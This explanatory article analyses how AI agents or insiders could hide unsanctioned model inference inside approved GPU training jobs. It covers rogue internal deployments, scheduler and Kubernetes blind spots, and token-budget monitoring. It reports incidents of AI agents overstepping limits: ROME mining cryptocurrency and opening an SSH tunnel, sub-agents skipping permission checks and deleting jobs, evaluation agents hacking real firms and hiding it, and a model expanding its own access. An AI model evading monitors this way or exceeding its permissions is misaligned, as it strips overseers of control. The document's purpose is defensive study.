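# Hiding unsanctioned model inference inside approved training or evaluation jobs

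## What unsanctioned inference inside an approved job is

Companies that develop large AI models divide their computing hardware among jobs, which are programs that someone submits to run on stated machines for a stated time. An approved job has passed the company's checks for a declared purpose, such as training a model on new data. Unsanctioned inference inside an approved job is the use of part of the job's hardware to run a model for another, undisclosed purpose. A person may write the job's code, or an AI agent may, meaning a model that works through a task by writing code, running it and reacting to the results.

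Agents now do a large share of this work. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the leading developers acknowledge running tens of thousands of agents internally at any given time, and OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 agent workdays per human researcher per day. Few people can read all the code these agents write, so it matters what a company's approval of a job covers.

### One fine-tuning job, from request to finish

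A cluster is a group of servers with fast links between them. Each server, called a node, usually holds several GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic for AI models. A model is a file of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone who can load the weights onto suitable hardware can run the model.

Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further, so that it answers questions about tax law more accurately. The researcher writes a training script and requests one node with eight GPUs for 12.5 hours, or 100 GPU-hours. The request goes to a scheduler, a program such as Slurm that queues requests and matches them to free machines. The scheduler checks who is asking and how much they may use. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) points out that even a hijacked agent can pass such checks because its credentials are valid. The scheduler then grants an allocation,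 which is a set amount of memory and time on eight specific GPUs, and starts the script.

The script first copies the weights from storage into GPU memory. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 of the 640 gigabytes available on eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. The researcher saves memory by training only a small set of added weights (a LoRA) while the original ones stay fixed. The model then processes a batch of examples, the script computes a loss, which is a number measuring the output's error, and an optimiser adjusts the trainable weights to reduce the loss. Training repeats these steps with further batches.

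In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training examples. It writes several answers, called rollouts, to each practice question, a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Producing rollouts is inference, also known as sampling, in which the model runs forward and emits one token (a piece of text) at a time. Every few hundred steps, the script also pauses training to run inference for an evaluation, in which the model answers questions it did not train on. The script periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights so far. After saving the last checkpoint, it exits, and the scheduler frees the GPUs and records 100 GPU-hours against the project.

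Some approved training jobs legitimately spend much of their runtime sampling from a model. The scheduler's record of 100 GPU-hours would look the same if some of that sampling had served an unapproved purpose.

### Rogue deployments and the narrower definition

Buck Shlegeris described this kind of diversion in *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, a 2024 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. He proposed sorting the catastrophes that a powerful model might cause by whether they involve a "rogue deployment", which is a deployment of the model without the developer's safety measures. One such measure is a weaker, trusted model that reads everything the stronger one writes. In a catastrophe without a rogue deployment, the measures run the whole time but fail to stop the harm. A catastrophe with one happens in two steps. First, something goes wrong under the safety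 measures that lets a copy of the model run without them, and then that copy does the damage.

A rogue deployment can be external, on hardware the developer does not control, or internal, in the developer's own datacenter. Shlegeris thought people underrated the internal kind, and named three sorts of actor who might start one: the model itself while working as an agent, an employee, or an outside hacker who cannot get the weights out and so uses them where they are. The amount of compute could vary enormously. At the top of the range, a model has compromised the datacenter so thoroughly that it uses most of the machines without anyone noticing. At the bottom, a model has written an unauthorised scaffold that runs on compute meant for a fine-tuning run with 100 authorised GPU-hours. (A scaffold is the program that calls a model again and again and carries out the actions it proposes.)

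The example at the bottom of that range is the subject here, and three conditions mark it off:

- The organisation approved the allocation on which the work runs.
- Some of the work serves a purpose outside the one for which the organisation approved the job.
- The people who approved the job do not know of that purpose when the work runs.

Rogue deployment and unsanctioned inference can overlap, but a rogue deployment is defined by missing safeguards and unsanctioned inference by an undeclared purpose. If an agent sends a few private questions to a sampler and a monitor reads every output, the inference is unsanctioned but the safeguards are still in place. If a team declares its purpose but carelessly leaves the monitoring off, Shlegeris would count that as a rogue deployment even though the team hid nothing about its purpose. Diverting GPUs from an approved use also doesn't always involve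 inference. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* reports that the experimental agent ROME used its training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency.

Three neighbouring problems call for different defences. If an agent submits a new job without permission, the job has no approved allocation, and a reviewer can compare its entry in the scheduler's records with the list of approvals. Copying the weights out of the datacenter means moving a very large amount of data across the network boundary, which Shlegeris expects upload limits to make fairly easy to detect. He suspects that rogue internal deployments are harder to prevent because they don't require moving data across that boundary. Rogue deployments are easier to end, though, since the developer knows where the machines are and can switch them off.

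The last related case is the misuse of an existing model service. Anthropic's 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview distinguishes a "complete instance with its own accelerator chips" from a client with specially privileged access to an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a service. Such a client uses the service's GPUs, so the evidence appears in the service's request logs and barely in the job's own GPU use. The October 2025 post *Rogue internal deployments via external APIs* also describes an internal agent that takes its instructions from a less closely monitored public version of the same model.

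### Three forms and the traces they leave

Unsanctioned inference can run as a separate process beside the job's own work. In a follow-up post from September 2024, Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*, Shlegeris gives this as the easiest way to imagine a rogue internal deployment. In his scenario, the model writes its own agent loop on the machine where its code runs and uses that machine's GPUs. If that program loads its own copy of the 70-billion-weight model, it fills another 140 gigabytes of GPU memory, and the approved work may slow down as the two compete for the chips.

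Unsanctioned inference leaves fewer traces when it uses a sampler that the job already runs. A reinforcement-learning job keeps a sampler busy with rollouts, and the same sampler can answer other requests without a new process or a second copy of the weights. The sampler then generates more tokens than the training loop and evaluations take in, but this is visible only if someone has recorded both counts.

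The job can also run extra training steps on unapproved data or towards an unapproved goal. This is only loosely "inference", but it exceeds the job's approval in the same way, and a secretly trained model is of little use until someone samples from it. The traces are extra optimiser updates, reads from undeclared datasets, and perhaps unexplained checkpoint files. Altered weights, if saved, remain after the job ends and can be used in a later one, whereas sampled text may be lost.

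The forms can occur together. A table in *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* lists a scenario in which an insider uses fine-tuning access to make a personal chatbot, removes its safety training, trains it on dangerous data the developer had withheld, and runs it without monitoring. This requires extra training and then a process to serve the resulting model.

### Why a small deployment could matter

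Shlegeris argues that even a few stolen GPU-hours are serious because starting a rogue deployment is much easier than causing a catastrophe. An AI that is not wildly more capable than people would need a great many actions to cause a catastrophe, because amassing wealth, weapons or influence on that scale is hard, and each monitored action is another chance to catch it. Shlegeris estimates that someone who already has the weights at hand could start a rogue deployment with about twenty lines of simple Python. From then on, no monitor reads what the model produces. On this view, even a deployment limited to 10 GPUs for one hour, a tenth of the compute in the fine-tuning example, could take thousands of actions in sequence while looking for a way to set up a longer-lasting one.

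The figure of two thousand actions an hour is somewhat high. In a single chain, it leaves less than two seconds per action, which is tight for a large model that reasons at length before it acts, though running several chains in parallel would ease that. Shlegeris's description of these actions as "unrestricted" raises a more important concern. Without a monitor, nobody checks the model's output, but the job's permissions still determine which files and machines its code can reach. A job confined to its own node and storage has few routes to anything larger, so the argument is much stronger for jobs with broad permissions.

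Shlegeris also allows that an AI might need only a few actions to sabotage the training of its successors, for example by tampering with their data. This would be an exception to the claim that catastrophes take many actions, and a small deployment would then be dangerous even if it never grew.

Anthropic's report categorizes rogue deployments by duration. It covers persistent ones under their own heading, and those that last less than a few days under the targeted undermining of safety research. A one-hour deployment would count as transient, even if its only use was to prepare a persistent one. Anthropic accepts that a single successful launch of a persistent deployment could have serious consequences, but adds that an agent that runs for a long time must also get past safeguards that do not exist yet.

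### The premise: weights and compute within reach

An agent can do this only if it has access to both a model's weights and the hardware to run them. Access to the hardware is easier to grant. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists write access to experimental code and the ability to launch training runs among the powers that developers can give internal AI systems. Shlegeris expected that agents with GPU-heavy tasks would often submit jobs to a queue such as Slurm, because sharing the machines makes better use of them.

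An agent does not ordinarily have access to its own weights. Shlegeris's follow-up post divides the work among three computers. An inference server holds the weights and generates text. A scaffold server keeps track of the agent's task, sends requests to the inference server and interprets the replies. An execution server runs the code that the agent writes. When an agent works on somebody's laptop, the laptop is the execution server. The weights stay in the developer's datacenter, and the agent's code can't reach them any more easily than an outside hacker could.

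Fine-tuning removes that separation if the script and the weights share a machine. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, from October 2025, offers an "informed guess" that 90% of the researchers at frontier developers whose work involves fine-tuning do it with scripts on machines that have access to the weights. The guess comes from outside those developers and is more than a year old. If it is close to right, an agent that takes over such a researcher's work would usually have the same access. The extent of that access depends on the job. A run that fine-tunes a small model for a formatting task may give the agent access only to that model.

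Controls against theft do not rule out unsanctioned inference inside an approved job. According to the security blog rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the controls in Anthropic's latest risk report include two-party approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing bandwidth. Bandwidth limits restrict only data that leaves, and this kind of inference doesn't need to send any out. Two-party approval reduces the number of jobs that can load the weights, but a fine-tuning job that needs them will still have them.

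Many jobs could be run without giving agents direct access to model weights. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes Tinker, a fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines that handles scheduling, GPU allocation and checkpoints. The user's program sends instructions to compute a loss and its gradients, to update the LoRA or to sample, and the model stays on the provider's servers. Redwood Research suggests that developers build the same thing for internal use. An agent could still request unapproved samples from such a service, but it would not control the server, which could log every request. Some research would not fit this arrangement, chiefly the study of models' internal workings, and the extra network traffic might make training less efficient. Shlegeris argued in 2024 that whether rogue internal deployment is a problem depends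 on the interface agents need for their work, and that it is probably a big problem if they do much of their research with direct access to weights.

### Hard cases

An engineer might add a few lines to the tax-law script so that the model prints sample answers every fifty steps, as a check for bugs, and then forget to remove them. The request didn't include this sampling, but it serves the job's own purpose, so it falls outside the definition. If a colleague copies the script for another project where nobody reads the answers, the sampling is wasteful but still has no hidden purpose. Comparing each job's reported work with its GPU use could flag both jobs, and the remedy is to delete the lines or declare them.

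An agent that runs a model to finish its assigned task sooner is harder to classify. Anthropic finds it "at least somewhat plausible" that a rogue internal deployment could help with some tasks, for instance by getting around permissions or rate limits, and that its model might attempt one for that reason. Suppose the agent in charge of the tax-law job needs more practice questions, reaches a limit on the shared inference service, and loads a second copy of the model on the job's GPUs to write them. If the questions feed the same training run, the inference serves the approved purpose and so is not unsanctioned under this definition. It may still well be a rogue deployment, because the shared service had monitoring and the private copy has none. If the agent instead uses the tax-law job's GPUs to speed up an unrelated assignment and tells nobody, all three conditions hold. This is true even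 if somebody assigned the other work, because the approval covers only the tax-law job.

An employee who runs a private experiment inside an approved job, and keeps it from the people who approved the job, also meets all three conditions, whatever their motive. Shlegeris's examples of employees who might run a model without authorisation range from would-be terrorists to people who skip safety steps out of laziness. If a company lets its researchers spend a share of their compute as they please, the approval already covers the experiment and there is nothing to detect. Otherwise, the GPUs do the same extra work whether the code was written by the employee or by an agent using the employee's account, so an investigator who finds that work still has to establish who wrote the code.

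## Why approving a job does not control what runs inside it

Software handles most job approvals on a large cluster. It checks each request against a user list, quotas and sometimes a few local rules, then grants the GPUs. A person may also read the job's code or its stated aim. These checks happen before the job starts and do not control what the GPUs then compute or who benefits from the results.

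### From submission to completion in Slurm

The researcher, or an agent using the researcher's account, submits the tax-law job with a command called sbatch. According to the *sbatch* manual page from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, the command sends the scheduler's controller a batch script, a short file containing the resource request and the commands to run. Slurm does not copy any other files. If the batch script contains a command to run train.py, the controller receives that command but not train.py, which stays on shared storage until the job opens it.

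Slurm authenticates the sender, which establishes the account behind the request but not whether a person or an agent is using it.

The quota check only limits the amount of resources that a job or account can use. SchedMD's *Resource Limits* explains that an administrator can cap the number of GPUs in a job, its running time and the total GPU-minutes that an account may use. Slurm rejects a job that asks for too much time, and it may kill running jobs when their account reaches its total. These account limits have no effect until an administrator turns on enforcement. Even then, a cap on one type of GPU doesn't apply to a job that requests GPUs without naming a type. With every limit in force, a job that runs on eight GPUs for 12.5 hours would still use the same amount of quota whatever it computes.

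SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API* describes a plugin that sites can use to enforce local rules. The plugin sees the job's parameters, the sender's user ID and the batch script, and it can log, change or reject the request. SchedMD advises that it finish as quickly as possible, because the controller holds internal locks while the plugin runs and only one instance can run at a time. The plugin therefore suits simple checks, such as whether a job has a time limit, but a careful review of a training program has to happen elsewhere.

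The scheduler then matches the request to free machines with the right features. At launch, a background program on the node validates a signed credential and, according to SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide*, confirms that nobody has cancelled the job since the controller issued that credential. The program does not compare train.py with the version that existed at submission.

When a job ends, Slurm plugins can log how it ended and what resources it used. By default, Slurm collects figures such as memory use from a job's tasks every 30 seconds, but does not collect data on energy, network or file-system activity. Like total GPU-hours, these figures do not distinguish approved model sampling from unapproved sampling.

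### The same steps in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs programs in containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs. A user creates a job by sending a request to the cluster's API server, and the Kubernetes documentation describes three checks on that request. Authentication identifies the sender, typically from a certificate or a token. Authorization checks whether a policy lets this user perform this action on this kind of object, such as creating a job in the tax project's section of the cluster. Admission control can also read the contents of the new object, so a rule can reject a job that names an unapproved container image or requests too many GPUs. Quotas also apply at this stage, and a rejection by any admission controller ends the request.

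Kubernetes then stores the job, a scheduler assigns it to a node with free GPUs, and a program on that node fetches the image and starts the container. If the container's main program exits without an error, Kubernetes marks the job complete.

Checking the image gives more assurance than anything in Slurm's basic sequence, because it ties the job to a known package of software. The check doesn't cover a script that the container downloads after it starts, or a settings file on a shared disk. Kubernetes also keeps an audit log of requests to the cluster's API. A program that samples from a model on GPUs its container already holds makes no request to that API, so the log doesn't record it.

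### When the job changes after the check

Security researchers call this kind of weakness a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. In *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues quote a 1974 description by McPhee, in which somebody deliberately changes the checked values between a validity check and the operation that relies on it. One of their examples is a mail server that adds messages to a user's inbox file. The server first confirms that the inbox is not a link to another file. If the user replaces the inbox with a link to the system's password file just after that check, the server writes the message to the password file instead.

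In the tax-law job, the interval begins when a reviewer reads train.py and its settings file. The job may then wait in the queue for hours, and Slurm has not copied either file. If someone edits the settings during that wait so that the job loads a different model, the job starts under an approval of the old version. The interval continues after launch because the script can read new files until it exits. Slurm checks for late cancellations because of a similar race, but that check covers only cancellation.

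A file race on one machine usually has a window of milliseconds, although Tsafrir and colleagues describe a technique that lets an attacker stretch it. A cluster's queue leaves a much longer window without any such technique. The general remedy is to check the object itself, not its name. A reviewer could record a fingerprint of the exact code and settings, and the launcher could refuse to start anything that doesn't match, as with signed code. This guarantees only that the job starts with what the reviewer saw. If the reviewer overlooked a few lines that sample from the model for another purpose, the job would still match the fingerprint with those lines in it.

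An agent that checks files before acting on them can have the same problem, because the files can change after the check. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark of 66 realistic tasks to measure this, and their three defences combined reduced the vulnerabilities in executed runs only from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only one other paper on the problem, which concerns agents that use web browsers. So there is little evidence about how well an agent would review cluster jobs whose files can change.

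### When approved code works for someone else

A job can run exactly the approved code and still serve an unapproved purpose. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. It also wrote debugging output to whatever file the user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler, which Hardy called a confused deputy, had one authority from the system and another from the user, and it had no way to tell the operating system which one it was using.

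Suppose the tax-law project moves on to reinforcement learning, and the job takes its practice questions from a shared folder. The job has permission to load the 70-billion-weight model because the project needs it. A colleague who has no access to that model puts unrelated questions in the folder, and the job answers them. Comparing the running code with the approved code would show no difference.

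Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output, so it could not use the first to carry out the user's request. In the reinforcement-learning job, the sampler could similarly reject any question that arrives without a token issued for the approved question set.

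This works against outsiders, including some who hijack an agent by planting text in its data. *Attestation is All You Need* addresses that kind of hijacking. It helps less if the agent that wrote the job wants the extra output for itself, because that agent's code may hold the token legitimately.

### What least privilege can and cannot remove

Under the rule of least privilege, a program or user has only the permissions its task requires. For the tax-law job, this could mean read access to one checkpoint and one dataset, write access to one output folder, and no way to reach the internet or submit further jobs. With so few permissions, a small deployment would have little chance of preparing a larger one.

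The rule does not stop the inference itself. A reinforcement-learning job needs weights, GPUs and a working sampler, and it needs the same things to sample for another purpose. Removing any of them would stop the approved work. Least privilege can remove the sampler only from jobs that don't need one. Even then it is only a precaution, since Shlegeris's estimate of twenty lines of Python suggests that a replacement would take little code.

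### Why AI jobs make the problem harder

Approving a job does not control what runs inside it in ordinary scientific computing either, but a job there might run the same weather simulation for years. AI jobs change much more often, and agents now write many of them. If one agent writes a job's script, settings and description, a reviewer who finds that they match learns only that the agent was consistent.

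A training script may also load its weights, data, settings and scoring functions from separate places after the job is approved. In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the model writes programs during the job, and the job runs them in a sandbox (an isolated environment) to score them. Reviewers cannot read these programs when they approve the job because the model has not written them yet.

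The amount of legitimate sampling matters most. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured training runs on models with 32 billion weights. With answers limited to 16,000 tokens, rollouts took 84% of the time for a programming model and 91% for a mathematics model. They took more than 95% when the limit was 32,000 tokens or more. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reported smaller shares for a 14-billion-weight model trained on 32 GPUs, with rollouts taking 72% of the time for mathematics, 66% for programming, and 71% for tasks in which a second model judged the answers.

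The share of training time spent on rollouts depends heavily on answer length. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) measured this share using shorter answers typical of a working service. Rollouts took 49% of an average training step, and 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. *SortedRL* (2026) predicts that the share will grow as models train on longer tasks with many turns.

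These percentages mostly describe elapsed time, not GPU work. In a common arrangement, every GPU must wait for the longest answer in the batch before training can continue. He et al. observed that the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout stage. A job could therefore have idle GPU time even while its rollouts were running normally, and extra inference might not delay its finish. More efficient systems reduce this idle time. RollPacker, for example, can start training on idle GPUs while the last answers are still being generated.

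In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns from a fixed collection of text, and most of the computing goes into processing that text and updating the weights. An evaluation job involves a great deal of sampling and no weight updates.

| Job | Sampling the job needs | Approximate share of running time | What a reviewer can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Occasional test answers from a checkpoint | Very small | When the tests run and how long they are |
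| Reinforcement learning | Several answers to each practice question at every step, and sometimes a second model's judgements | From about half to over 95% of a training step in the measurements above | The number of answers, but their length only roughly |
| Evaluation | Answers to a fixed set of test questions | Nearly all, if the test asks for written answers | The number of questions and attempts, and the maximum length of an answer |

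Sustained sampling in a pretraining job would therefore need an explanation. Sampling is expected in an evaluation job, but a reviewer can calculate an upper limit on the tokens by multiplying the number of questions by the attempts allowed and the maximum answer length. Token counts are harder to predict for tests that use tools or simulated environments, because the number of turns may vary.

Reinforcement learning jobs generate a lot of text, and the amount is hard to predict. The average answer in one of He and colleagues' runs grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps. Some systems also deliberately generate more answers than they use. In the setting that Gao and colleagues tested, RollPacker starts 1.25 times as many questions as most steps need and 1.25 times as many answers to each, or about 1.56 times as many answers in total. It keeps the ones that finish first, so roughly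 36% of the answers it starts do not contribute to that step's update. A job can therefore have a legitimate reason to generate more tokens than it trains on.

There may also be little left to inspect afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) notes that standard methods typically discard rollouts after the round of updates that uses them. Unless the developer keeps the rollouts, an investigator cannot read what the sampler wrote and has only the new weights and perhaps some summary statistics.

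### Narrower approvals and their price

The obvious repair is to approve something more specific than eight GPUs for 12.5 hours. The person requesting the job would attach a purpose statement that software can read, and the organisation would compare the job with it while the job runs. For the reinforcement-learning stage of the tax-law project, the statement might contain:

- the purpose: more accurate answers to questions about tax law;
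- the models: one named 70-billion-weight checkpoint to train and one 7-billion-weight judge;
- the workload: 200 steps of 128 questions, with eight answers to each;
- the sampling budget: 250 million tokens for the model in training.

Existing schedulers can require a basic statement about each job. The cloud provider TensorWave's *Job Submission Lua Plugin* lists "ensuring jobs have comments" as a use for Slurm's submission hook, and a site could require those comments to follow a fixed format. The hook would confirm only that the fields are present, because the job hasn't started. The comment is also a poor permanent record, since Slurm allows the plugin to clear it at any time until the job finishes. A site would want to store the approved statement where neither the job nor its author can change it.

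Once the statement exists, a monitor can check the job against it. A third model in GPU memory would contradict the list of models, whereas without the list a monitor could not tell an unauthorized model from a legitimate judge. A job that sampled 400 million tokens would have exceeded its budget, and its owner would have to explain why. If the statement is false, an investigator can point to the specific declaration the job broke instead of reconstructing what the reviewer meant to approve.

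Software can count tokens, but it cannot easily tell whether an answer about company structures serves the tax-law project or someone's private plan. The budget must also leave some margin. The job above produces 204,800 answers, or about 205 million tokens if the average answer has 1,000, which leaves 45 million unused. An agent that spent 1,000 tokens on each action could take 45,000 actions within that margin, far more than the few thousand in Shlegeris's one-hour deployment. A token budget of this kind therefore limits large diversions much better than small ones.

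Setting the budget from the maximum answer length would make the margin even larger. In Gao and colleagues' runs, three quarters of the answers had at most about 1,100 tokens, while the limit was 16,000. Even if every remaining answer had reached the limit, a budget that allowed 16,000 tokens for each answer would have been more than three times what the job used. A tighter budget based on early answers can be too small. If the answers grow tenfold during training, as they did in He and colleagues' run, the job would exceed that budget while running as its owner intended.

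A monitor could use smaller budgets that the job's owner renews every few dozen steps, with the recent average length as a guide. Each renewal would take someone's time unless software granted it automatically, and automatic renewal would let a slow increase through. AEGIS, the system in *Attestation is All You Need* that ties a signed profile of allowed behaviour to each Slurm job, has a related weakness. It does not count an action as a violation unless the profile restricts it, so demanding uses still need a person to review the profile.

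Having to state a job's purpose and expected token use in advance burdens exploratory research the most. A researcher trying to find out why a model fails may change the judge, add a second checkpoint and sample thousands of extra answers in one afternoon, for good reasons that nobody could have listed that morning. If every change needs a new approval, the work slows down, and people have an incentive to write "general model research" as the purpose and ask for ten times the tokens they expect to use. Such statements would satisfy the format but give a monitor almost nothing to compare with the job's actual activity.

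Approval would be more workable if its strictness depended on which model's weights a job loads. Experiments on small models could run under a broad purpose and a daily token limit, without approval for each change. Jobs that load the most capable models would need a specific statement of purpose, and someone other than the job's author would estimate the budget. Some exploratory research needs the most capable models, and the organisation would then have to accept either slower experiments or an approval too broad to reveal much misuse.

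## Recorded cases and developers' own risk assessments

As of December 2026, there is no publicly known case of hidden model inference inside an approved training or evaluation job. The closest recorded case involved ROME, an Alibaba agent that used its training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. In other incidents, agents worked on a sensitive cluster without monitoring or attacked real companies during approved tests. Anthropic and the evaluation group METR have also used mostly indirect evidence to estimate how easily an agent could run a model in secret.

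### ROME's mining on training GPUs

ROME is an agent for programming and other multi-step tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on its development, describes the mining in a section on safety data. The mining happened while ROME was producing rollouts for reinforcement learning, which involved calling tools and running code in a sandbox.

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, which checks network traffic against security rules, flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. Nothing in the training results had pointed to a problem. Some alerts were for attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and others were for traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected an ordinary security failure, such as badly configured limits on outgoing traffic or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training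 runs.

The team then compared the alert times with system telemetry and the records of individual training episodes. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent had called tools and run code, and the model's logs recorded the agent starting the steps that led to it. In one instance, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Such a tunnel starts from inside the network, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop it, and someone at the other end can use it to reach the machine. The agent had also diverted GPU capacity meant for training to cryptocurrency mining.

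The mining meets all three conditions for unsanctioned use of an approved job. It used GPUs that belonged to an approved training run, it served another purpose, and the team did not know about it.

Neither the tunnel nor the mining was requested in the task prompts or needed for the tasks. ROME's developers concluded that both were "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools freely under reinforcement learning, and that current models remain markedly underdeveloped in safety, security and controllability. They searched the whole dataset's logs for similar behaviour. They also built new training examples in which an ordinary task contains a security trap and the agent safely avoids it.

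Separate records agreed on the timing, which is good evidence that the agent's actions set off the traffic. The evidence about why it acted is much weaker. Calling the mining "instrumental" suggests that it helped the agent pursue some goal, but the developers do not identify the goal or report who would have received the coins. The published account also does not rule out that the agent installed a package with a miner hidden in it. The practice tasks drew on more than 20,000 public code repositories, and such a package could have produced the same alerts.

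The developers also do not report how many GPUs the agent diverted, for how long, in how many episodes, or what the mining earned. They mention higher operating costs but give no figure. They do not say whether training slowed down or whether GPU measurements looked unusual before the firewall raised its alerts, which would have been the most useful detail for anyone trying to detect hidden work from a job's use of compute.

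### How mining differs from hidden inference

A cryptocurrency miner earns nothing until it submits its results to a mining pool or the currency's network, so it normally has to exchange data with other machines. The firewall detected this traffic. Hidden inference can run without sending any data out, so a firewall may have nothing to flag.

Mining and hidden inference also involve different calculations. Mining typically runs a hash function, a fixed procedure for scrambling data, an enormous number of times, which a training job has no reason to do on its GPUs. Hidden inference consists mostly of the same matrix multiplications as the approved work. Studies of detecting miners from GPU counters and power readings therefore provide little evidence about whether the same readings would reveal hidden inference.

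Mining is harder to prevent in one respect, because it can run in any job with a GPU and a network connection. It doesn't need model weights, so a company cannot stop it by restricting access to its models.

People have also diverted research computers to mining. In 2014, the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported that a researcher had mined bitcoin on foundation-funded supercomputers at two universities. The mining used more than $150,000 worth of computer time and produced bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000. The universities said the researcher may have tried to hide the mining, for example by connecting to one of the machines through a mirror site in Europe. A miner who does not pay for the hardware can gain from using it very inefficiently, and so could an agent that wanted a few thousand answers from a model.

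In 2018, the BBC reported that several staff at Russia's nuclear research centre in Sarov had been arrested for trying to mine bitcoin on one of the country's most powerful supercomputers. As with ROME, the network connection led to the discovery. The machine was supposed to stay offline, and the attempt to connect it to the internet alerted the centre's security department.

### Unmonitored agents on an Anthropic cluster

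Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes an incident in which unmonitored agents worked on a cluster with very sensitive resources. According to rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task there. Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use, and its automated offline monitoring, which checks agents' transcripts afterward, did not cover it either. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off. The sub-agents were also unmonitored, and one deleted a large number of jobs.

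Anthropic found the sub-agents because of the missing jobs. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and deleted others by mistake, but it cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record. It has since added blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks.

*Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's admission that its offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all usage on such clusters. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It was also building controls on internal inference to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

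Nothing in these accounts suggests that the sub-agents worked on anything except the assigned task, so this was not unsanctioned inference. It does resemble a rogue deployment in Shlegeris's sense, because the agents ran without the usual safeguards, although the cause seems to have been carelessness. Hidden inference would need the same kind of access, and the agents were discovered only because of the damage they did. An agent that used this access to sample from a model for an hour would have deleted nothing, so Anthropic would have had no missing jobs to investigate.

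### Approved evaluations that reached real targets

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in an approved evaluation had gone beyond the evaluation's purpose and broken into the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. Investigations by METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 700 agents had acted together and often tried to hide what they had done, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

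The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that in six of those runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that ran the test environment, knew of the error until additional monitoring revealed it.

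That review missed a set of test sessions. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed until August.

In these cases the models were running for an approved purpose, but their actions on the internet exceeded it. The cases are still relevant to detection, because one attack went undetected for about seven months even though Anthropic had transcripts to search and the attacks had affected outside organisations. Hidden inference might be harder to detect, since it may leave no transcript and affect no outside organisation.

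The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that hidden inference has not happened. The known incidents were found through alarms, damage and deliberate reviews, and a quiet process on an approved job's GPUs might trigger none of these. Companies also choose what to publish. thezvi points out that Anthropic describes the failures in its August report as a "representative sample", so there are others it did not describe.

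### Anthropic's assessment of persistent rogue deployments

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) considers six ways Claude Mythos Preview could contribute to serious harm. One is a persistent rogue internal deployment, meaning one that lasts at least a few days. Anthropic lists four factors that reduce this risk and rates the strength of each.

| Mitigating factor | Rating | Anthropic's reasoning |
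|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to start such a deployment | Weak | Tests found no goals that would motivate this kind of power-seeking, but unusual prompts might still lead to an attempt, and so might a difficult task |
| The model is unlikely to use one for harm | Moderate | There is no evidence that a deployment created as a side effect of a task would go on to serve harmful ends |
| Monitoring and related safeguards | Weak | A launch would have to get past staff, automated checks of transcripts and reviews of code changes, but a single success could be serious |
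| Broad-based compute-use monitoring | Weak | Hardware for inference is so valuable that staff may notice when something unwanted is using it |

The motive Anthropic finds plausible is getting around limits to finish a task. The company had already seen Mythos Preview do something similar during training, when the model sometimes expanded its own access after something blocked it.

A model that breaks rules to get a task done may not try very hard to hide it. Anthropic argues that if Mythos Preview recklessly copied its weights to an outside server for this reason, it would probably not do so covertly. The same reasoning could apply to an unsanctioned deployment inside the company. This is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic also reports rare cases in which earlier versions of the model actively obscured what they were doing.

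The description of "broad-based compute-use monitoring" is about people rather than an automated system. Many employees do work that could lead them to notice and investigate unwanted use of accelerators, the chips that run AI models. A moderate number could notice high volumes of unwanted, privileged requests to the company's model services.

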